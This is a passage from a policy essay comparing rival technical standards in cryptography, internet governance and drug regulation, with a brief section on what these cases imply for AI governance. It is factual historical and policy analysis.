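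This rivalry was useful because every entrant had a reason to find faults in the others and could see exactly how the rival designs worked, and a judge with no entry of its own could act on what they found. Perrin points out that NIST ran the AES contest and also standardized Dual EC, so we can learn little about a standard's quality from its country of origin. We can learn more from whether outsiders could inspect the design and get an answer to their objections.

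Foreign scrutiny of public designs continued after AES. In 2004 and 2005 a team led by the Chinese mathematician Wang Xiaoyun found serious weaknesses in two widely used hash functions, MD5 and the NSA-designed SHA-1. NIST responded by speeding up the move to newer functions and holding another open contest. Wang later led the design of SM3. The Chinese team needed the published specifications and a scientific community that would believe its results, but no treaty or joint regulator.

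The current test is replacing RSA, elliptic curves and other public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break. NIST opened a contest in 2016 and accepted 69 first-round proposals from around the world. In August 2024 it published its first three standards. The most widely needed is ML-KEM, a key-agreement method from a mostly European team. Researchers caught some bad designs late in the contest. SIKE had reached the fourth round when two researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core.

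In February 2025 China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards issued a worldwide call for quantum-resistant algorithms, covering public-key methods, hash functions and ciphers. After Dual EC, Chinese officials have an obvious reason not to depend on NIST, although they also have a long-standing policy of using domestic technology. In January 2025 South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica, had chosen four algorithms from its own national contest. Rivalry played little part in that choice, which shows that countries sometimes want their own standards even when they trust the other side.

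In 2026 the Chinese programme was in its second year, while cryptographers, including Chinese researchers, had been trying to break the design behind ML-KEM since 2017. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten the type of problem ML-KEM depends on, and specialists in several countries dropped other work to check it. Within eight days two of them had independently found an error that invalidated the result. The main risk of separate standards is losing this kind of scrutiny, since the best analysts on each side have less reason to study an algorithm that only the other side uses.

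### Whether rival ciphers protect against failure

The best argument for having several ciphers is that any one of them might fail. How much a second cipher helps depends on how people use it. Suppose two ciphers each have an independent 5% chance of containing a fatal flaw.

| Arrangement | Chance that a given message is exposed |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses one cipher | 5% |
| Each bloc uses its own cipher | 5%, but only a 0.25% chance that both blocs fail together |
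| Every message passes through both ciphers | 0.25% |
| Computers accept either cipher, and an attacker can choose which | 9.75% |

Separate national ciphers don't make an individual user safer, but they make it less likely that encryption will fail worldwide at once. Encrypting data with both ciphers, one on top of the other, makes everyone safer. Supporting both but letting an attacker influence which one is used is worse than having only one. This happened in FREAK and Logjam, where browsers and servers supported strong encryption but an attacker could make them use a weak option.

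More options also mean more code in which to make mistakes. Beurdouche and colleagues tested eight TLS libraries and found serious flaws in six. They attribute the flaws to the way programmers combined the message sequences for different options, each of which might have been sound by itself. A company that sells in both China and the West may have to maintain two sets of algorithms, and the set that fewer customers use will probably get less testing.

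There is also evidence against relying on a single standard. Adrian and colleagues found that a huge number of servers shared a few standard 1024-bit primes. They estimated that an agency could do the preparatory calculation for one of these primes with hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which is within the NSA's means. Nobody would spend that much to attack a single server, but doing the calculation for one shared prime would let the agency passively read traffic to 18% of popular encrypted websites. A second prime would let it read traffic to 66% of one common type of virtual private network. Longer keys or a move to elliptic curves would fix this problem without the need for a Chinese or Russian cipher.

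The post-quantum standards also show that one standard-setter can provide most of the redundancy that people hope to get from rival blocs. In March 2025 NIST selected HQC as a backup for ML-KEM because it relies on a different mathematical problem, and planned to finish that standard in 2027. Browser makers already combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. A Chinese algorithm would add to this redundancy if it used different mathematics and foreign cryptographers had spent years trying to break it. A close relative of ML-KEM that few people outside China had studied would mainly add another algorithm that programmers could implement incorrectly.

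## Internet governance: shared protocols and national controls

A country can use its own cipher at home without losing much, but if it used its own version of the internet's basic protocols, its computers could not exchange data with other countries' computers unless somebody built translators at the border. Governments that distrust each other therefore have a strong reason to share some technical rules. They have mostly done so since the 1990s, while their rules on content and personal data have diverged.

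### Three layers

The internet's bottom layer moves data. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives connected devices numerical addresses, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) lets networks announce which addresses they can reach, and the domain name system translates website names into addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, writes most of these protocols. ICANN, a non-profit organization in California, coordinates names, and five regional registries hand out addresses. RIPE NCC, the registry in Amsterdam, serves France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine.

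Certificates form the middle layer. A certificate is a digital statement that a website is genuine, signed by a company or agency called a certificate authority. The browser checks the signature against a list of authorities that its maker trusts. Most people use a browser from Google, Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla, so these four American organizations largely decide which authorities can vouch for websites.

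The top layer, which consists of national rules on what people may publish and what companies may do with personal data, split long ago. China blocks Google and Facebook. In March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and Russia blocked Facebook. China, the EU and Russia all kept using the same underlying protocols.

### Signed routes, a standard that rivals share

When a network announces a route, BGP gives neighbouring networks no way to check that the route is valid. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses. The route spread to networks abroad and made YouTube unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

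The remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce it, and other networks discard announcements that conflict with the signed statements. *pqRPKI* (2026) puts the coverage of signed statements at roughly 58.8% in 2025. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) cites a measurement in which only 27% of networks enforced the checks, mainly because the others feared that a mistaken statement would make them lose legitimate traffic. The 27% figure probably understates the protection, since many of the largest carriers do check, and a false route doesn't spread far without them.

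Adoption of route signing does not follow the lines between blocs. In September 2024 the White House reported that about 70% of routes in Europe were signed, compared with 39% in North America. North America lags partly because many universities, companies and agencies got their addresses before the registries existed and never signed contracts with them. China's large state carriers were among the biggest holders of unsigned addresses in 2025. Russian networks can sign theirs through RIPE NCC, as French ones do. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) found that the five shared registries distribute 91% of the signed route data.

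The common standard has protected one side from the other at least once. In March 2022 the Russian provider RTComm announced a false route to a range of Twitter's addresses, probably in a clumsy attempt to cut off access to the site inside Russia. Many foreign networks ignored the announcement because Twitter had signed that range. A similar false route from Myanmar had spread further a year earlier, before Twitter signed.

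### WAPI: a secret cipher for Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi's original security protocol, WEP, was so badly designed that by 2001 researchers could recover its keys from intercepted traffic. In 2003 China adopted a national replacement, WAPI, and announced that it would become compulsory for wireless equipment in 2004. WAPI's cipher was secret, and only eleven Chinese companies had access to the details. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them.

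The American government complained that the rule would keep foreign companies out, and China deferred it in April 2004. China then sought ISO approval for WAPI, which was competing with 802.11i, an American-led standard commonly known as WPA2. EE Times reported that Chinese delegates walked out of a meeting in Germany and accused ISO of favouring the American design. China published WAPI's cipher, SM4, in January 2006, but that was too late to help. In March, only 22% of ISO's voting members supported WAPI, while 86% supported 802.11i. According to InformationWeek, a perceived lack of openness about WAPI's security was a major concern.

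Critics objected that outsiders had had almost no chance to examine WAPI, though nobody had shown that it was weak. WPA2 still served users well, because it was a great improvement on WEP and cryptographers everywhere could study it. In 2017 two Belgian researchers found a serious flaw in WPA2's key setup that affected nearly every Wi-Fi device in the world. The common standard had spread the flaw, but it also meant that one repair worked for everyone.

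Both sides had commercial interests. Redmond Channel Partner's *China's wireless encryption standard rejected* (2006) points out that Chinese companies would have had a head start and could have licensed their technology abroad, while American chipmakers preferred the standard they already built. China tried again, and the Linux Wireless wiki records that WAPI won a majority in an ISO vote in January 2010. The American and British bodies objected that a separate standard would diverge from Wi-Fi as Wi-Fi developed. China withdrew the proposal in 2011. By then its regulators were requiring phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI as well, and manufacturers, including Apple, added it alongside the international standard.

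### New IP: a redesign that nobody had to adopt

In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese telephone companies and a government research institute made a more ambitious proposal. They asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, to start work on "New IP". They argued that today's protocols could not guarantee the speed and precision that future uses such as holographic calls would need. The Internet Society's *An analysis of the New IP proposal to the ITU-T* (2020) examines their vision of "ManyNets", a future with many different kinds of network. Critics worried that a redesign led by governments and telephone companies would build in more central control, including the power to cut off particular users.

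The IETF answered in March 2020 with a letter, *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"*. CERNET, China's education and research network, published the text in Chinese and English. The IETF warned that replacing the existing protocols from the top down would create isolated networks. It also said there was no evidence that ordinary improvements to those protocols could not meet the stated needs. The IETF was also defending its own authority over the protocols, since it told the ITU to send it any proposed changes first.

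European organizations also opposed the plan. RIPE NCC used its ITU membership to object, as Hogewoning explained in *Do We Need a New IP?*, and ETNO, the association of European telephone companies, declined to support it. According to the Internet Society, the sponsors renamed the proposal "Future Vertical Communications Networks" in July 2020. It never became an ITU standard.

New IP had no effect on users' security because nobody deployed it. Even ITU approval would not have obliged anyone to deploy it, since the ITU's technical recommendations are voluntary. Deployment was a much higher barrier than a committee vote, because companies that wanted to reach the rest of the internet would have had to pay for New IP and still keep the old protocols.

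### Kazakhstan's certificate and the browser makers

Certificates are easier to subvert, because a user can add a new certificate authority to a device in a few clicks. If a government persuades people to install its certificate, equipment at the internet provider can intercept their connections to Facebook and present a fake Facebook certificate signed by the government. The browser accepts the fake certificate, so the equipment can decrypt and read the traffic before passing it on to Facebook, and the user notices nothing.

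Kazakhstan passed a law in 2015 to allow interception of encrypted web traffic, but dropped the plan after several organizations sued. It also asked Mozilla to add its certificate authority to Firefox's trusted list. Mozilla refused, citing incomplete audits and the risk of interception. On 17 July 2019, internet providers started telling customers to install a state certificate for their own security. Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* that the system intercepted connections to 37 of the 10,000 most popular domains, including 20 Google services and 7 linked to Facebook. That choice of targets suggests surveillance. Interception affected about 7% of the 6,736 servers they tested when they connected from North America, and 24% when they connected from inside Kazakhstan.

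People who refused the certificate were no better off, because most of the affected sites would not open over a suspect connection. The government switched the system off on 7 August, after 21 days. Google and Mozilla then blocked the certificate in their browsers, even for users who had installed it. When providers tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked that one too, as Erwin and Wilson (2020) announced in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan*.

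The blocks limited the practice but did not end it. *Kazakhstan*, a study by the censorship-measurement project OONI, found the same technique on at least 19 networks between 2021 and 2024, under four state authorities. It affected at least 14 domains, mostly news sites and other sites that the government apparently wanted to block, and the certificates did not work in Firefox. The government could no longer use the technique to read people's messages, but it could still stop them from reaching pages.

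Companies in California protected Kazakhs from their own state without any foreign government having to act. They could do this because nearly everyone in Kazakhstan used their browsers and because researchers abroad could observe the interception directly. The browser makers have used the same power against certificate authorities from both friendly and rival countries. They dropped the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011, after a hacker used it to create a fake Google certificate that someone then used against Iranians. They took action against the Chinese state registry CNNIC in 2015 and the American company Symantec from 2017.

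### Russia's certificates after the sanctions

Russia is a harder case because the push for a split came from abroad. Four days after the invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the global name system and help revoke their certificates, and asked RIPE NCC to withdraw Russian members' addresses. *Impact of Ukraine's Requests to Block Russia's Access to the Internet* (Campbell and Gahnberg, 2022) describes these requests. ICANN and RIPE NCC both refused, so Russia and the rest of the world continued to share one system of names and addresses even in wartime.

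Certificate authorities are separate businesses, so each had to decide how to respond to sanctions. DigiCert and Sectigo revoked Russian organizations' certificates or refused to issue new ones, as Böck reported in *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions*. The Russian government set up its own authority and told people to install its certificate or use a Russian browser that already trusted it. Yandex, which makes the main such browser, says the authority assures users that a site is genuine. The American digital rights group EFF warned that the authority could also let the state inspect traffic.

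For four years, few sites seem to have used the state certificates. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) found them on 17 of about 165,000 Russian sites in mid-June 2026. The sample included only sites with valid certificates, so it may have missed some. The free American service Let's Encrypt covered about 74% of the sample, and GlobalSign, a Japanese-owned company, covered 13.4%.

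GlobalSign had begun revoking certificates two days earlier. It said that new industry rules made checks against sanctions lists compulsory from May. ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026) reports that another Russian technology site disputed this. That site says the requirement dates from 2022 and that GlobalSign had probably been relying on an exemption for services that keep the internet secure. By November foreign certificate authorities had revoked 11,000 certificates belonging to 1,300 Russian organizations, according to Kommersant's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026), and GlobalSign was planning another round.

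In July Russia's digital ministry advised everyone to install the state certificate (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Минцифры рекомендует установить российский сертификат для доступа к сайтам*, 2026). By August seven large banks were using it, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers*. To check a balance online, their customers therefore have to trust an authority that could impersonate any other site to their browsers. Kazakhstan's interception has been measured, whereas the Russian state may or may not have used its certificate this way. But the sanctions exposed more people to that risk, probably unintentionally.

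Browser makers have less power in Russia than they had in Kazakhstan, because if they blocked the Russian certificate outright, many bank customers would switch to Yandex Browser, where the block would not apply. TechRadar also reports that some Russian organizations obtained certificates from TrustAsia, a Chinese authority that follows the international rules and is accepted by the main browsers. Their users were safer with a supplier from another bloc that followed the common standard than with a separate national standard.

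Governments friendly to the United States also dislike browser makers' power to reject certificates. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognize certain certificates from authorities that member states approve. Hundreds of security researchers objected. The final text allows browser makers to act against such a certificate only when they have substantiated concerns about a breach.

### What Europe did after Snowden

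European demands for separate infrastructure grew sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on NSA mass surveillance, the same leaks that exposed Dual EC. Deutsche Telekom proposed keeping German traffic on German cables. In February 2014 Chancellor Angela Merkel, whose own phone the NSA had reportedly monitored, called for a European network so that emails would not have to cross the Atlantic.

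Most of the routing plans were never carried out, and they would have given limited protection. Germany's intelligence service cooperated with the NSA, and Europeans would still have sent data across the Atlantic whenever they wrote to Americans or used American websites. The courts had more effect, because in 2015 and again in 2020 the EU's highest court struck down agreements that let companies send personal data to the United States. It ruled that American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough.

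Changes to the shared protocols probably did more for ordinary users. In 2014 the IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack that protocol designers should counter. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates the following year. Only a minority of web traffic was encrypted at the time of the leaks, but by 2020 the share was 74–95%, according to figures cited by Sundara Raman and colleagues. Distrust of the American government led engineers, many of them American, to strengthen a standard that people in Russia and China also use.

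### How far the GDPR spread, and whether it worked

Data protection is the standard example of the Brussels effect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, requires a legal basis such as consent for using personal data. People can see and delete what companies hold about them, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

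The written rules spread. The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 120 countries with data privacy laws in 2017 and 162 in 2023. Many of these laws followed earlier European rules, but those of Brazil (2018), Thailand (2019) and Kenya (2019) closely followed the GDPR. Japan and South Korea tightened their laws partly to obtain a European Commission ruling that lets data flow to them freely. That incentive came from the Commission's power over data transfers, not from companies' product decisions.

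China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also borrows heavily from the GDPR, and its maximum fine is higher, at 5% of turnover. But it leaves state agencies wide powers over the same data and requires large holders to store it in China. A rival bloc can evidently copy a rule on companies without accepting the limits on government that came with it in Europe.

Only some companies behaved as the theory predicts. In 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent, which put them outside the GDPR. Keeping two sets of terms is cheap for a company that already knows where its users live.

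There is some evidence that the GDPR affected websites it did not cover. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites and found that they reduced their connections to outside technology companies after the GDPR, even when the law did not apply to them. The reduction may not have lasted. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used about 15% fewer such companies for European visitors a week after the law took effect, but that the number had returned to its old level by the end of 2018. Google's relative share grew in the meantime.

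Consent has worked poorly too. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only about 12% met minimal legal requirements. Aridor, Che and Salz studied a company that collects data for travel websites and found that it could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR took effect, so some people did use their new rights. Both studies cover online tracking, where privacy improved much less than the worldwide count of laws would suggest. They don't measure other possible benefits, such as quicker notice of stolen data.

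### Two cybercrime treaties and a UN review

Governments have also competed over treaties. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 commits about 80 countries to outlaw hacking and help each other collect electronic evidence. Russia and China never joined, and Russia objected that one provision let foreign police reach data across borders. In 2019 Russia persuaded the UN General Assembly to start work on a global alternative. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and more than 60 governments signed it in Hanoi the following October. Russia, China, the EU and the United Kingdom signed, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect after 40 ratifications.

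The competing treaty reuses much of the Budapest text, so the core offences are similar. Critics, including human rights groups and large technology companies, object mainly that states can use it to request evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticism of the government. The convention rules out any interpretation that permits the suppression of human rights, and it allows a state to refuse a request. How much that helps will depend on which state receives the request. Neither treaty obliges its members to exempt researchers who look for security flaws without permission, and such researchers supplied most of the public warnings in the cryptography case.

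The broader institutions have proved durable. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished WSIS+20, its 20-year review of the internet policy goals governments set at the World Summit on the Information Society. The outcome reaffirmed that companies, engineers and civil society groups should share in running the internet, although China and Russia have long wanted governments to have more authority over it. It also made the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum cannot issue binding rules, which helps explain why rivals could agree to keep it.

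### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A network loses value when it splits. Ten people on one network can form 45 pairs, while two separate networks of five can form only 20 in total. Anyone who leaves a common protocol loses connections in this way, and that loss contributed a lot to the defeat of New IP. AI models have no such built-in penalty. A hospital in Nairobi gets the same help from a Chinese model whether or not anyone in Berlin uses it, so blocs lose much less by splitting over AI than by splitting the internet.

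AI also lacks a gatekeeper like the browser. Mozilla could disable the Kazakh certificate on users' computers with an update, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. AI is also harder to inspect from outside. Researchers in North America detected Kazakhstan's interception by connecting to servers in the country, whereas finding out what a model can do without its safeguards often requires the developer's cooperation.

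None of these governments weakened security to finish something first, so the internet cases, like export-grade encryption, provide little evidence about the race model. But parts of AI resemble a network, such as the protocols that software agents use to interact with each other and with websites. Common security rules are more likely to be adopted for these protocols than for the models themselves, since an agent that cannot work with foreign services is less useful to its owner.

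## Medicines: common trial standards and the Covid-19 vaccine race

Medicines, like AI models, lack the built-in penalty that internet protocols impose on countries that adopt different standards. Still, the main drug regulators, including China's, now use largely the same methods for testing medicines, though each decides for itself what companies may sell. This arrangement has so far survived American worries about Chinese biotechnology and an open race for a Covid-19 vaccine.

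### Three phases and a decision

Companies usually test a new medicine on people in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take it so that researchers can look for obvious harm and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, perhaps a few hundred patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of people to receive either the new medicine or a placebo or existing treatment, then compare the results. Vaccine trials often need tens of thousands of people, because most participants would not catch the disease even without the vaccine.

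A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. It can approve the medicine, refuse it, or ask for another trial. It also inspects factories and some of the hospitals where the trials took place.

Small trials miss uncommon harms. If none of the n people in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A trial of 76 people therefore cannot rule out a side effect that affects one person in 25. With 20,000 people, the highest rate that cannot be ruled out is about one in 6,700. This is why regulators continue to collect reports of harm after approval.

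### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as a non-prescription sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. By then, Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*.

The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. At the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, and Kelsey kept objecting. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, the application offered anecdotes instead of clinical data, and a Merrell executive pressed her with calls, letters and visits. Early in 1961 she read in a British journal that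 some long-term users had nerve damage, and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide that November, after a German paediatrician linked it to severe birth defects.

Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the number at more than 2,500 in Germany and 17 in the United States. Several of the American mothers had taken thalidomide obtained abroad, but the American number would still have been lower if Merrell had not already given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it called trials.

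Separate regulators limited the damage here. Under mutual recognition, where one regulator accepts another's tests or approvals in place of its own, Americans could have bought thalidomide in 1960. East Germany's medicines committee also turned it down. Rivalry had little to do with Kelsey's decision, so the case supports fragmentation but isn't evidence about racing. Uncomfortably, Kelsey learned of the nerve damage from patients in a country that had approved the drug sooner.

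The FDA did not discover that thalidomide caused birth defects, although the story is often told that way. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the drug was still under review and that the FDA might eventually have approved it. The FDA says Kelsey refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate. Both accounts can be true. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects, but her insistence on better evidence gave others enough time to discover them.

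Rules then tightened in the United States and Europe. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. Britain set up a drug safety committee in 1963, and from 1965 European Community law required member states to approve medicines before sale.

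### The cost of caution

Fewer new drugs appeared in the United States after 1962. The annual average fell from about 50 in the late 1950s to 17 in the late 1960s, and some drugs reached patients in Britain years before they reached Americans. Critics called this the drug lag.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 drug law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law. He then estimated the missing drugs' value to patients as the difference between what patients would have been willing to pay and what they would have paid. With a straight-line demand curve, this equals half the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the actual price, multiplied by the quantity sold. For example,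 if a million prescriptions sell at $4 each and the highest price anyone would pay is $10, patients gain $3 million.

The law might still have been worthwhile if it had kept useless drugs off the market. Peltzman reasoned that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they find it useless, so if such drugs had been common before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped off faster in those years than later. He found little sign of this. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports his estimates that the amendments halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one, and imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death.

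McGuire, Nelson and Spavins replied in 1975 that doctors often cannot tell whether a drug helped or the patient would have recovered anyway. A useless drug can therefore sell well for years. Other critics noted that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too, perhaps because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. To address this, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978, and still attributed a substantial part of the American decline to regulation. So the lag was real, but Peltzman's figure for its cost is much less certain, since it depends on sales being a good guide to whether a drug works.

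The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to count the lives a drug would save. William Wardell, the pharmacologist who popularized the term "drug lag", estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Some British patients who took it then developed severe eye and abdominal damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Wardell was still right about the class of drugs, because similar ones turned out to save lives after heart attacks.

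Regulators have a personal reason to be slow. Victims of a harmful drug and their lawyers can blame the official who approved it, but nobody can identify the patients who died because a good drug came late. This can keep standards high, and occasionally too high, even when another country moves faster.

### Speed and withdrawals in the United States and Europe

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and approval became much faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that the fee laws were worth $5–19 billion to consumers. It converts the overall gains into well over 100,000 years of life, and estimates that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The calculation uses market values, so it shares some of the weaknesses of Peltzman's.

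By the 2000s the lag had reversed. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA approves drugs three to four months faster than the EMA* describes a study that found the FDA was two to three months faster than the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Canada's regulator in 2001–2010. For 2011–2015, PharmTech's *Study Compares Regulatory Review at FDA with EMA* (2017) gives a median review time of 306 days in the United States and 383 in Europe. The FDA also approved more new medicines, 170 to the EMA's 144. According to NovaMedica (2017), the FDA was faster for drugs for cancer, blood diseases and rare diseases, but not for other kinds.

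If faster approval made drugs less safe, the faster country should withdraw a larger share of them. Britain approved more drugs than the United States and approved them earlier, but Wardell and his colleagues found that, from the 1960s onwards, both countries withdrew a similar share of new drugs for safety reasons, at a few percent. Hurrying within one agency may still cause harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times.

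Withdrawals are a crude measure, because regulators also respond to harm by adding warnings and because two regulators can make the same mistake. American and European authorities both approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, largely on the same company trials, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Reviewing the same evidence twice gives much less protection than testing a product twice, which was also the problem when many bodies approved Dual EC.

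### How the ICH shares methods without sharing decisions

Until the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a drug in America, Europe and Japan often had to repeat similar tests for each. Regulators and drug companies from all three founded the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990 to stop this duplication. By 2021 it had produced nearly 70 guidelines, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). The best known, Good Clinical Practice, sets out how researchers should run a trial, protect the participants and keep records. Another sets a common format for drug approval applications.

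Experts from regulators and industry draft a guideline, and all members try to agree on it. The regulators then consult the public, and they alone vote on the final text. Each regulator must still put the guideline into effect in its own jurisdiction. The FDA, for example, adopted the latest version of Good Clinical Practice in September 2025, eight months after the ICH finished it, according to the law firm Sidley Austin (2025).

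The ICH does not approve medicines. Regulators can read the same application and disagree, as they did in September 2010, when the EMA suspended the diabetes drug Avandia and the FDA kept it on sale under tight restrictions. American and European regulators rely on each other's factory inspections, which involve more routine questions, but they have never agreed to accept each other's judgment on whether a new drug is worth its risks.

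Harmonization can make a written rule weaker than the strictest one it replaces, even without any rivalry. The FDA had expected companies to give a new drug to dogs or other non-rodents for 12 months before long-term human use, while Europe had asked for six. The ICH settled on nine in 1998. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that compromises of this kind had lowered safety standards in the name of scientific progress. Defenders replied that the last months of dosing seldom revealed anything new. Nobody has shown that patients suffered from the change.

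China's drug regulator joined the ICH in June 2017. Weng (2017), an official at the Chinese embassy in Washington, explained why in the presentation *CFDA Reform and ICH Membership*. Only 79 of the 291 new drugs that reached the American market between 2004 and 2014 were available in China, and new drugs typically arrived three to five years late. The regulator had only 120 reviewers in 2015 but increased that to 600 within two years, and China's supreme court warned that people who fabricated trial data could face criminal charges. Weng expected ICH membership to mean "survival of the fittest" for Chinese drugmakers.

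China also wanted to sell abroad. FDAnews' *China Joins ICH as Full Regulatory Member, Pledges to Implement Guidelines* lists faster entry for foreign medicines and a more competitive domestic industry among the regulator's aims, and an official described similar aims to CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. The United States had given Chinese companies a further incentive. Bollyky (2026), in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, told Congress that a 2008 FDA rule let companies support American applications with foreign trial data, and that China responded with sweeping reforms, including joining the ICH. He presents this as a Chinese strategy for exploiting permissive American rules. The reforms also fit Vogel's prediction that access to a rich market leads poorer competitors to adopt stricter methods.

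### A cancer drug tested only in China

In 2022 the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly asked the FDA to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug. Their main trial, ORIENT-11, had taken place entirely in China. The FDA asked its outside cancer advisers whether the results applied to Americans.

Mezher (2022), in *FDA officials, advisors cast doubt on foreign-only clinical strategy*, reports the FDA's objections to the sintilimab trial. The trial compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although American patients could already get Keytruda, a similar drug that extends life. It mainly measured how long the cancer took to grow, while the FDA had approved earlier drugs of this kind because patients lived longer. The participants were younger and more often male than American patients, and fewer had smoked. Researchers had not updated the consent form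 to mention Keytruda's approval. FDA inspectors visited two of the 48 hospitals and found unreported side effects.

The companies answered that they had designed the trial for approval in China and had followed E5, the ICH's guideline on foreign data. E5 allows a company to extend results from one region to another, if necessary with a small extra "bridging" study. FDA officials could also appeal to the ICH's common rules. They preferred a later guideline, E17, which favours running one trial in several regions at once.

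The advisers voted 14 to 1 for further trials. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), they were persuaded that the drug was safe and effective in the people who took it and doubted that its effects would be very different in Americans, but they still wanted proof. In March the FDA declined to approve sintilimab and recommended a multiregional trial that would compare it with standard treatment and measure survival (Healio, 2022).

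The evidence that this was protectionism is mixed. Lilly had promised to charge about 40% less than its competitors, so American patients lost a possible cheaper option. The companies had also taken conference remarks in 2019 by Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, as encouragement for their plan. He replied that the world had changed and that conference remarks were not policy. However, OncLive reported that one adviser told the meeting that no country, including China, would accept data from a single foreign country. The dated comparison would also have been a weakness in a trial run in the United States. The FDA's later conduct suggests that it does not reject data simply because they are Chinese. In April 2025 it approved another Chinese cancer drug, penpulimab, with support from a trial conducted only in China, whose investigators it had inspected.

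Regulators can agree on how to run an honest trial and still disagree about which treatment to use as the comparison, which patients to include and how much benefit is enough. Two AI testing bodies that agreed on every procedure could likewise disagree about whether a model was safe to release.

### The American position on Chinese trial data

Chinese research has since grown too large to treat as an exception. China's share of the world's drug-development programmes rose from 8% in 2015 to 32% in 2024, while the American share fell from 48% to 37%, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*. Early trials are quicker and cheaper in China.

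In a statement published on 2 September 2026, four senior FDA officials promised more inspections of foreign trials and said they would publish more of the findings. They also warned companies to "think again" before relying on sites that the agency could not inspect, as BioSpace reports. The officials denied that this was protectionism and named no country. The statement came after three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, which had led American legislators to call for the FDA to reject data from any Chinese site it had not recently audited. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) notes that the underlying legal requirements, such as ethical review, informed consent and access for inspectors, are long-standing.

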